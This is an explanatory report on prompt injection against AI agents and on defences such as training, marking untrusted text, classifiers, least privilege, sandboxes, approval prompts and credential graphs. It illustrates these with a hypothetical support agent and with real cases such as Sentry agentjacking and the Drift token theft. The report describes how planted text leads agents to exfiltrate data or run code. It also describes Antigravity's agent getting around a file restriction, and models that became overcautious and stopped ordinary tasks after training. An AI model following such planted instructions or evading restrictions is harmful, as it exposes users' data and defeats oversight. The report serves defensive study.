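Both methods change how likely the model is to follow injected instructions, and an attacker can look for situations that the training missed. Damianakis and Psounis identify six parts of an injection that an attacker can alter, including its apparent source (the text may imitate the format of a developer's message), the reason it gives for complying, and the role or situation it describes. A model trained to ignore fake developer messages might still be misled by a ticket that describes the user's task as already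 finished.

Training can also make a model too suspicious. In He and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, completed 40% of ordinary tasks before imitation training and only 15% to 16% afterwards. Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, fell from 62% to between 49% and 54%. Reinforcement learning did less harm, though Llama still fell to between 26% and 30%. He and colleagues suggest that the imitation-trained models may have learned to stop whenever a document contained a command. *PISmith* (2026) left one hardened model out of an agent test because it completed too few tasks to be worth attacking. Larger models may have a milder form of this problem. Bao Yilong (2026) reports for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that OpenAI found its GPT-6 models sometimes mistook obstacles in its tests for prompt injections.

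### Marking untrusted text

Larkfield could also wrap each retrieved ticket in labels and tell the model never to obey anything between them. Some versions put an unusual character between the words, so that every part of the passage is marked as retrieved. Marking is easy to add to a commercial model because it changes the tokens the model reads, not its weights. David C notes that Microsoft found several kinds of marking made injection harder, and that even simple tags can help.

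An attacker who knows the label can write a fake closing label in the ticket and put the instruction after it. Larkfield could prevent this by choosing a new random label for each request. Whether the model respects the label would still depend on its training.

The engineer's note would carry the same label as the planted ticket, so a model that never followed instructions in labelled text would ignore both. If Larkfield told the model to follow only reasonable suggestions, the attacker would try to write one that seemed reasonable.

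### Screening text with classifiers

In this setting, a classifier is a separate model that estimates whether a piece of text contains an injection. Some examine the text itself, and others examine the main model's internal activity as it processes the text. The system can then block the text or raise an alarm, so this defence changes what reaches the model.

The simplest filters look for known phrases, but David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A trained classifier recognises more of these rewordings, but its judgement is still statistical, and an attacker who can query it can keep revising the text until it passes.

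False alarms are the other problem. The web scan found roughly one injection per 100,000 addresses. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean pages. In 100,000 pages, it would probably catch the one injection but also flag about 1,000 harmless pages. Larkfield's false alarm rate might be worse than 1%, since legitimate tickets contain many commands. Even correctly blocking an injection can cause problems, because the blocked message may also contain what the user needs. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, gives the example of a detection tool that discards emails and so interferes with the user's task.

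Safeguards outside the model can still help a lot. Anthropic tested browser agents built on four of its 2025 models and gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. For Claude Opus 4.5, improved safeguards cut the share of successful attacks from 8.0% to 1.4%, while an older set cut it only to 7.6%. The benefit may be smaller against a very persistent attacker. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic found that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

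### Attackers who adapt

Many tests use a static set of attacks, written beforehand and tried once each. A real attacker can watch what the agent does, change the text and try again. The developer may also have trained the model on the attacks in a published set. Damianakis and Psounis found that widely used agent benchmarks cover only some ways of building an injection, and that attackers in a public competition favoured some of the ways the benchmarks neglect.

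A defender can look safe when tested only against an attacker's first attempt. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model sees the defender's replies and changes its approach over several rounds. In the first round alone, the attack success rate (the share of trials in which the attacker reaches the stated goal) was 0% to 1%.

*PISmith* compared static and learned attacks on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025 with defences against injection. All the static attacks tested failed, while an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in the great majority of cases. He and colleagues also tested their own hardened agents against static and adaptive attacks. Static attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, while attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries broke up to 10% of tasks. Part of this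 gap arises because the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on 40 tasks they had picked as weak spots.

Any success rate therefore has to be reported with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would again be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, about 13 times the single-attempt rate. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The actual rates were lower, probably because attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost always failed in others.

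The attacker could make quite a few attempts on Larkfield's agent by sending tickets and reading the replies. Someone who guesses which commercial model Larkfield uses could test the attack on that model first. Attempts on the live system leave traces, however, and David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, which may come from an attacker still refining the text.

### Attack success rates for 2026 models

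Most of the figures below come from system cards, the safety reports that laboratories publish with their models. VentureBeat also reported on the card for Claude Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers the next model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's results from August 2026, and Bao gives the GPT-6 results from October. OpenAI reports the GPT-6 results as the share of attacks resisted, so the table shows 100% minus that share.

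| Model | Setting | Attempts behind the figure | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards) | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | 7.03% (2.09% with safeguards) | VentureBeat |
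| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average over all attacks | 3.77%, 3.32%, 2.94% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol, Luna | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average over all attacks | 2.87%, 4.20% | Bao |

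How easily an agent is hijacked depends as much on the setting as on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in coding but was fairly easy to hijack through a graphical interface. The attack success rate in coding rose from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, probably more because the attacker was stronger than because the model was weaker.

Opus 5 does look like a real improvement over Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reports that resistance to injection was where it gained most in tests of agent safety. Even so, finding no successful attacks in 129 scenarios doesn't establish a rate of zero. If attacks worked in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of this size would still find none about one time in twenty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. But Opus 5.5 also refused openly malicious requests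 less often than any other model in the comparison, so the two kinds of resistance don't necessarily improve together.

OpenAI's results show that instructions hidden in documents are much harder to resist than direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, these indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time, compared with about 0.05% for direct ones. The GPT-6 version of Sol did better on indirect attacks than its predecessor. Luna did worse, unless OpenAI changed the test in between. TechRepublic points out that these percentages aren't the chance of a breach in a company's own system, which also depends on who attacks it and how often.

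Outside tests have had similar results. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without the user noticing. They succeeded against every model. Gray Swan designed the competition with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and with laboratories including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so it wasn't wholly independent of the industry.

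Comparing models from different laboratories is harder. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan collected 85 records of agents at work and replayed each on the Beam model from the point where an outsider could have inserted text. The report advises caution about comparisons because Gray Swan's automated attacker had trained against Claude models and a replayed record may not suit a different model. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) takes its method from a study of 14 models, using an adaptive attacker and changing one condition at a time. This would make it easier to tell whether the model, the setting or the attacker caused a difference.

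### When more training attacks don't help

Laboratories increasingly use automated attackers to train their models as well as to test them. OpenAI built one through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other, and uses it to harden new models. OpenAI says in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models have already saturated the common robustness tests. This does not necessarily mean that a developer should collect as many successful attacks as possible and train on all of them.

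He and colleagues tested this assumption in November 2026. They ran two automated attackers, one of them from *PISmith*, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, the *PISmith* attacker broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections. The other broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained separate copies of the model on each collection, and did the same with Llama 3.1 8B. Finally, they tested every copy on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using one static and two adaptive attacks that none of the copies had seen. The table shows how many tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked:

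| Model | Training method | Other attacker's collection | *PISmith* collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 (25.0%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Imitation | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 8 of 40 (20.0%) |

In three of the four comparisons, the model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack than the one trained on the smaller collection. The comparison is not with an untrained model, because Zorz explains that the researchers chose the 40 tasks after simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an untrained Qwen3-4B. The evidence is also weaker than "three of four" suggests, because the Llama collections were almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 injections, and the results differed by only one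 or two tasks. Only the Qwen3-4B comparisons involved a much larger collection, and in one of those the larger collection left the model slightly harder to hijack. The experiment shows that training on more attacks doesn't reliably produce a stronger defence, but it is much less certain whether it often produces a weaker one.

He and his colleagues think the attackers kept reusing a few tricks. Once an attacker finds that claiming the user's task is finished works, it can keep earning its reward by repeating the claim on other tasks. Both attackers had incentives for variety, but these measured differences in wording, so an attacker could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

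To check this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful injection worked, then reduced the descriptions to a list of basic strategies. Another model rated how well the list explained attacks from outside the collection, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-4B, the score for the smaller collection levelled off at about 0.20, and the score for the *PISmith* collection stopped improving early in training. The ratings depend on a model's judgement, so they support the explanation but don't prove it.

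The researchers then gave an attacker extra reward for successful injections that the known strategies explained badly:

extra reward = A × (1 − E)

A is again 1 if the attack succeeds, and E is the explanation score. A reworded version of an old trick has an E near 1 and earns almost nothing extra. The new collection's score on outside attacks reached about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama. The agents that lost at most 10% of the 40 tasks to adaptive attackers were trained on this collection, with a method that also taught them to check each action against the user's request. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original's 61.86%. Because the training method changed along with the collection, these results don't show how much of the gain came from variety. The adaptive attackers used a small model to write their injections, and a stronger one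 might have found more that worked.

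## How an instruction becomes a harmful action

Even well-defended models sometimes follow a planted instruction. The result depends on the model's tools and permissions. Suppose Larkfield's agent obeys the planted ticket and tries to email the customer's invoice history to an outside address. The agent has to collect the invoices and write the email, and Larkfield's software has to carry out both steps. The software will do so because the agent is allowed to search every old ticket, where customers often attach invoices, and to send email to any address.

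### Too many functions, too wide permissions, too little approval

OWASP's three root causes of excessive agency are all present at Larkfield. Two of the agent's tools do more than the job requires. The email tool accepts any recipient, although a support reply goes to the customer who wrote in, and the diagnostic tool runs any script the agent names, although the support desk uses only a few. OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command, and warns that an agent may still have access to a plugin from an abandoned trial.

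Permissions are a separate problem. The ticket search uses Dana's login, so it can open every customer's tickets although the request concerns only one customer. Even if Larkfield limited the tool to a single search function, the login would still give it access to all of them. The build server's token also grants too much access, and misusing it would do more harm.

Nobody reviews the email before it goes out. OWASP recommends human approval for high-impact actions, but Larkfield never classed email as high-impact because most replies are harmless.

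Fixing one of these faults may only change the attack. If the email tool could reply only to the customer on the open ticket, the invoices wouldn't reach the outside address. But the attacker could open a new ticket, put the instruction there and receive the invoices as an ordinary reply. To prevent that, Larkfield could limit the search to the customer's own tickets. The agent would then not have found the engineer's note, which was in someone else's ticket.

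### The compiler and the billing file

Security engineers met this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging information, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

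Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. Limiting the compiler's output to the user's own directory would have blocked people who had good reasons to send it elsewhere. Blocking the whole system directory would have been a problem for users who might have had legitimate access to it. Banning the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare then let a program specify whether it was using the user's authority or its own, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy concludes that the compiler "serves two masters" and has no way to keep their authority apart.

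Larkfield's agent is a confused deputy of the same kind. It acts with Dana's authority, while the text that directs it may come from Dana, an engineer or a stranger. When the agent sends an email, the mail server makes a decision of the form

allow(credential, operation, object)

The credential is Dana's session, the operation is sending, and the object is the message with its recipient. All three would be the same if Dana had wanted to send exactly that message, so any server rule based on these three that blocked the attack would also block Dana's own request.

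*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that, besides checking that a credential is valid, a system should establish whose authority the agent is using, for what task, and whether the content that prompted the call had the authority to do so. It reviews 89 sources and concludes that few documented deployments can reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards.

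Hardy's own remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends the same remedy for agents. Larkfield could give its agent a capability to answer one particular ticket instead of a tool that accepts any address, and text in a planted ticket couldn't give the agent a capability for another address. This works well for authority that can be granted before the agent starts reading. It doesn't control what the agent writes, so an attacker who opened the ticket could still ask for other people's invoices in the reply.

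### Permitted calls in a harmful sequence

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Larkfield's agent meets all three conditions. So did a tool server for GitHub that could read bug reports from anyone, open private code and publish proposed changes. The conditions can also come from separate tools. Willison points out that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources, and the makers of those tools can't protect a combination the user has put together.

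Suppose Larkfield adds a tool that reads the company's contact list, so that the agent can find the right engineer for a problem. A reviewer approves it because it can't send the list anywhere. Another reviewer approved the email tool months ago because it has no access to company data. Now the agent reads a planted ticket that asks for the contacts:

| Call | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
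| Search tickets about stalled exports | The agent may search tickets | Passes |
| Read the contact list | The agent may read contacts | Passes |
| Email the list to an outside address | The agent may email outside addresses | Passes |

Larkfield can't forbid email to outside addresses, because its customers have them. The harm comes from moving the list from one tool to another, and checking each call separately doesn't track that movement. A filter might recognise the list in the outgoing message, but an attacker could evade it by asking for a summary or an encoded copy. The filter could also block legitimate replies that include a colleague's address.

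Reviewing every combination of tools by hand would take far too long. Twenty tools need 20 approvals, but they form 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered sequences of three different tools. Surapani and colleagues list limits on the combined effect of calls among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) addresses the same problem in companies with several agents, whose permissions may combine across departments. It proposes looking for risky combinations during design, so that a company knows where to add approval or narrow a permission.

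Willison advises removing one of the three conditions, usually the agent's ability to send data out, because that tends to reduce its usefulness least. He therefore welcomed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began rolling out in June 2026 and which limits outbound requests by fixed rules that don't depend on a model's judgement. A planted instruction can still reach the model and distort its answer. The three conditions also cover only data theft. An attacker who wants the agent to delete tickets or publish a bad release doesn't need it to have access to private data. The later Rule of Two covers such changes as well.

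### Agentjacking

Coding agents are especially exposed because running commands is part of their work. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) demonstrates an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Many websites include a Sentry key in the code they send to visitors' browsers. The key only permits submitting errors, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish, but anyone can copy it and submit a fake error.

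Tenet's researchers wrote fake errors containing a section that looked like Sentry's own advice on fixing the problem. The advice was to run a software package that the attacker controlled. When a developer later asks a coding agent to deal with the unresolved errors, the agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server, treats the planted advice as guidance and runs the package. The package runs with the developer's privileges and can read the keys and tokens on the machine, which may give access to many other systems.

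Tenet calls this agentjacking and says, "Every step is authorized". That is true of each step separately, because Sentry accepts errors from anyone with the public key, the developer asked the agent to deal with them, and the agent has permission to run commands. Nobody authorized a stranger to run code on the developer's machine, but none of the checks in the sequence required that authorization.

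The researchers found 2,388 organisations with keys that an attacker could use, and saw more than 100 agents act on injected errors in controlled testing. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a success rate of 85% across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Agents ran the code even after being told to ignore untrusted data. An attacker could probably break into far fewer than 2,388 organisations this way, since the attack also needs a developer who connects an agent to Sentry and asks it to fix errors.

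Tenet also describes the attack as invisible to every security control, which is an overstatement. Tenet specialises in securing agents, so it stands to benefit from the claim. The package could have stolen much less in a sandbox without the developer's keys, and a developer who read the command carefully might have refused it.

### Giving the agent fewer tools

An allowlist names the tools an agent may use and blocks the rest. A single list for all the agent's work wouldn't help Larkfield much, because it has to include email, but a separate list for each task can be shorter. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool the model can see as standing authority, and argues that an agent should get a high-risk tool only when the task calls for it. This applies the principle of least privilege, under which a program has only the permissions its work requires.

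*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of such limits. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, a language model turns the user's request into a plan that lists the necessary tools. The plan can also restrict a tool's inputs, such as the recipient of an email, and make a tool available only after the earlier steps are complete. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the plan. In one test, a user asks who else is coming to an event, and the calendar entry contains an instruction to email an attacker. The plan lists only lookups, so the code blocks the email.

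The main results come from recorded runs of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on 76 tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for injection attacks on agents. Shavit replayed the runs and worked out which calls each set of rules would have stopped:

| Rules in force | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks blocked | Ordinary tasks blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | None | None |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
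| Tools and inputs, with free lookups | 4.3% | 8.8% | 25.4% |
| Tools, inputs and order | 2.0% | 31.1% | 40.4% |

In this setup, the agent can look up the user's own data without a check, because the damage comes when it writes or sends something. The attack success rates assume that flagged calls are blocked. The 8.8% figure therefore understates the burden, because someone would have to review flagged calls in many other tasks.

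This method can't avoid much of the loss, because at least 15% of ordinary tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out. Of all the measures, fixing the order of the steps caused the largest increase in blocked tasks. Adding it to the tool and input rules raised the share of blocked tasks from 16.2% to 31.1% and reduced attack success by about two percentage points.

The real losses may be smaller, because a replay counts a blocked task as a failure when a live agent might have found another way to finish it. A replay also assumes that a blocked attack is over, which favours the defence. AgentDojo includes a simpler defence, in which a model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts. In live runs, it cut attack success from 45.7% to 6.5%, and the agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 67.1% without the defence. Restricting tools may therefore cause few extra failures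 on ordinary tasks if the agent is told at the start which tools it has.

When Shavit tried the same attack on a newer model, GPT-5.2, with no defence, it failed in all 20 runs, though that is too few to rule out a success rate of several per cent. Other attacks succeed much more often on recent models. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports attack success above 90% for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash when the agents chose each step as they went. Success was generally lower when the agents made a plan first.

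Dana asked for a reply to the customer, so any sensible plan for that task includes the email tool. Larkfield would also need a rule restricting the recipient. But 61.2% of the steps in Shavit's plans had no limits on their inputs, because a plan can restrict only values that the user's request determines. The agent looks up the other values while it works, and a planted document may supply them.

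Agents also exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them, and developers can train them to do it less. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks and reduced such errors from 4.56% to 0.79%. They recommend using this training alongside permission checks and sandboxes, not in place of them.

### Sandboxes

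A sandbox limits which files and network connections the agent can access. The limits apply to whatever a command does, so a sandbox is more useful than an allowlist when the agent has a tool that can run any command.

Restrictions on an agent are weakest where they allow exceptions. Willison describes a January 2026 attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that could contact only approved internet domains. Anthropic's own service was on the approved list, so the planted instructions made the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account there. In November 2025, Google's Antigravity coding tool blocked its agent from opening a protected file with the usual file-reading tools, but the agent found that it could read the file through the command line, which the restriction did not cover.

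Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that each new ability needs configuration, and that any task requiring access to the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Larkfield could run its diagnostics in a sandbox quite easily, but it couldn't fully isolate the whole agent, because the agent has to answer customers.

### How often people read what they approve

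If Larkfield made Dana approve every tool call, she would have to notice one bad request among many ordinary ones. Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure doesn't prove that users approve them without reading. A research company got better evidence from a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent. Partway through each session, the company replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

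The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work and may have been less careful. But real users' settings suggest that they, too, are impatient with approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off altogether.

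People rejected 39% of plans when the agent showed them a whole plan, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Larkfield might make better use of Dana's attention by showing her one plan per case. She would need to see the plan again whenever the agent changed it, because a plan made before the search contains nothing from the planted ticket.

Anthropic now uses a classifier to approve most actions automatically. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' output, so text planted in a document can't reach it directly. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study. An earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

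The classifier's effect on injection is harder to judge. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, made 720 injection attempts in 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models with automatic approval. With approval switched off and no other safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The models themselves therefore stopped nearly every attack in this test, leaving few for the classifier to block. On 27 August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way past automatic approval. Willison endorsed Rehberger's advice to use a sandbox, restrict outgoing traffic and keep credentials away from the agent.

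### Is this ordinary access control?

A security engineer could fairly object that all of this is access control under a new name. Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988, and least privilege is older. OWASP also follows a standard principle when it advises having the downstream system check every request instead of relying on the model to decide what it may do. Surapani and colleagues say that none of the principles in their review is new. Larkfield should narrow Dana's login and the build token whether or not it ever gives an agent access to them.

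Tymshare's compiler and Larkfield's agent differ in how an attacker reaches a permission that the program doesn't normally use. The compiler wrote to its statistics file and to whatever file the user named. A patient engineer could find every place in the code where it wrote a file, and an attacker would have needed a flaw in the code to make it do something else. Larkfield's agent can make any sequence of calls that its tools permit, and nobody can list those sequences by inspecting the code. The text the agent reads affects which sequence it makes, so an attacker may need only a persuasive paragraph to make it use a spare permission that would matter little in the compiler.

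The permissions an agent needs also change with every request. A conventional program does roughly the same job each day, so an administrator can set its permissions once. Larkfield's agent may need the build server for one customer and only the manual for the next. Someone or something has to work out the permissions each time, and Shavit's blocked tasks show how often that goes wrong. Agents also respond differently when denied access. A conventional program that can't open a file usually reports an error, whereas the agent in Antigravity looked for another way to get access.

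*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) formally connects the problem to information-flow integrity, meaning whether untrusted data can influence trusted operations. In a conventional program, a developer can often rule out that influence. Larkfield can't, because its agent has to act on engineers' notes, but it could decide which parts of a call a document may influence. For example, it could let a ticket suggest a diagnostic but never an email address.

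## How inherited and supply-chain credentials extend the damage

An attacker who hijacks Larkfield's agent still has to work through its tools, one call at a time, but a stolen credential can remove that limit. The diagnostic tool runs any script the agent names, so a planted ticket could tell the agent to run a script that prints the build server's token and include the output in its reply. The attacker could then use the token from anywhere, without the agent, until it expires or someone revokes it.

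### Where an agent's credentials come from

Agents often start with credentials created for another purpose. When Dana signs in to the mail server, it gives her browser a session token, which the browser sends with every request so she doesn't have to retype her password. The agent works in the same session.

The sub-agent gets the build token from an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Engineers like this method because it keeps secrets out of the source code. But programs normally pass their environment variables on to any other programs they start, so every script the sub-agent runs on the build server can read the token, even if it doesn't need it. The malicious package in Tenet's attack could read the keys on a developer's machine in much the same way.

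Agents also use delegated tokens. Under OAuth, a common standard for delegation, a user signs in to a service and approves a list of permissions for an application. The service then gives the application an access token, which often lasts about an hour. The service may also issue a refresh token, which a thief would usually prefer because the application can exchange it for new access tokens without asking the user again.

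Plugins and tool servers often hold keys of their own. A server that connects an agent to a calendar has a key for the calendar, and anyone who can send requests to the server can use that key through it. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide to the protocol most tool servers use, points out that authorisation is optional in MCP and that many servers don't check who is connecting. The core specification also doesn't require tokens to expire.

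Inherited permissions can cause harm even if no secret leaves the machine. Azure DevOps is a Microsoft service where development teams store code, track work and run builds. In *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, Underhill (2026) reported in July that instructions hidden in the service can make a coding agent use the developer's permissions to open sensitive data.

Suppose Larkfield used Azure DevOps and let a contractor edit one project but not open the payroll project. A release engineer can open both. The contractor hides an instruction in the first project, and the engineer's agent reads it and opens the payroll data. Azure DevOps allows this because the engineer has permission. The barrier between the projects therefore works only if nobody with access to both lets an agent read the contractor's text. Underhill describes what such an attack can do, not how often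 it happens. But the attack needs only an agent with its developer's full permissions, which is common.

### Hostile components and leaked secrets

Supply-chain attacks can bring hostile code to an agent. Suppose Larkfield installs a stranger's tool server for looking up exchange rates and runs it on the build server. The tool server's code can read the same environment variables as everything else there, so a malicious author could take the build token without manipulating a model.

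The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from four other countries, describes a hypothetical company whose purchasing agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, the attacker's actions look like the trusted agent's normal activity, so the company takes longer to notice the attack.

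Publishing a malicious component can be easy. CYFIRMA's *Exploitation of Model Context Protocol in Agentic AI Deployments* reports that nine of 11 public registries of MCP servers accepted a malicious test server without reviewing it. A person or an agent still has to install the server. Shiqi Yang, Wenting Yang and colleagues (2026), who surveyed the components that agents pick up while they work, explain that models sometimes invent plausible names for nonexistent software packages. The same names recur across models and prompts, so an attacker can register a malicious package under one of them and wait for an agent to install it. Even a genuine package may depend on others, and common package managers let these run code during installation.

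A component can also change after someone has approved it. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for WhatsApp messages and to a malicious server. The malicious server offered a harmless tool description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The new description made the agent expose the user's messages, and the malicious server didn't need a WhatsApp credential because the trusted server already had one.

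Harm can also spread to other people when a hijacked agent leaks a secret they depend on. With Larkfield's build token, an attacker could publish a malicious release under Larkfield's name, and customers' computers would install it as an ordinary update. A stolen publishing token created the same danger for users of Cline, a coding assistant. If a Larkfield customer runs an agent on the same computer as the invoicing software, the malicious release may also be able to read that agent's credentials, and the attack can start again from there.

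### Counting what one token reaches

Larkfield can estimate how far the damage could spread by drawing a graph. Each node is a system or a secret. An edge from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can get access to the second. The reach of a node s is the set of all the other nodes that a path of edges leads to:

R(s) = {v ≠ s : there is a path from s to v}

Here is a simplified graph for Larkfield, with eight nodes and eight edges:

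| Whoever controls | Can get access to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Build token | Build server | The server accepts the token for every operation |
| Build token | Code repository | The token can read and change code |
| Code repository | Build server | The next build runs whatever code is in the repository |
| Build server | Cloud key | An environment variable holds the key for storing backups |
| Build server | Customers' computers | The server publishes updates that install automatically |
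| Cloud key | Customer database | The backups include a full copy |
| Customers' computers | Customers' bank keys | The invoicing software uses these keys to download bank statements |
| Dana's login | Customer database | Support staff look up customers' accounts |

The build token gives direct access to the build server and the code repository. The build server leads to the cloud key and the customers' computers, and these lead to the customer database and the bank keys. The token therefore reaches six of the other seven nodes, all except Dana's login, but an engineer who checked only the token's own permissions would see just the build server and the code repository.

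The next table shows what happens when Larkfield removes a single edge:

| Change | Nodes the build token reaches |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| The build server stops accepting the token | 6 |
| The code repository stops accepting the token | 5 |
| Larkfield moves the cloud key off the build server | 4 |
| An engineer publishes updates from a separate machine | 4 |

Making the build server refuse the token would not by itself protect the server, because an attacker could use the token to change code in the repository, and the next build would run that code. Larkfield would also have to make the token read-only in the repository. The token would then reach one node, but the sub-agent could no longer run its diagnostic, so Larkfield would need to give the sub-agent a different token with fewer permissions.

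The number of nodes is only a rough guide to the harm. Moving either the cloud key or the publishing step reduces the reach to four nodes, but moving the publishing step protects every customer's computers, which Larkfield couldn't repair itself. An edge also shows only that access is possible, not that an attacker would find it, and the graph contains only the edges someone at Larkfield knew about.

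### The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to take data from a large number of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that the sales software company Salesloft makes for business websites. Many businesses had connected Drift to Salesforce, which stores customer records and support cases, so Drift held tokens for their Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's advisory on the thefts (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the attackers used these tokens from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August.

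The attackers had been inside Salesloft's systems for months. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reports that they got into the company's GitHub account as early as March. There they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. When the article appeared in September, Salesloft hadn't explained how they got into either system. A secret in the downloaded code could have given them access to Drift's environment, but nothing in these reports confirms that.

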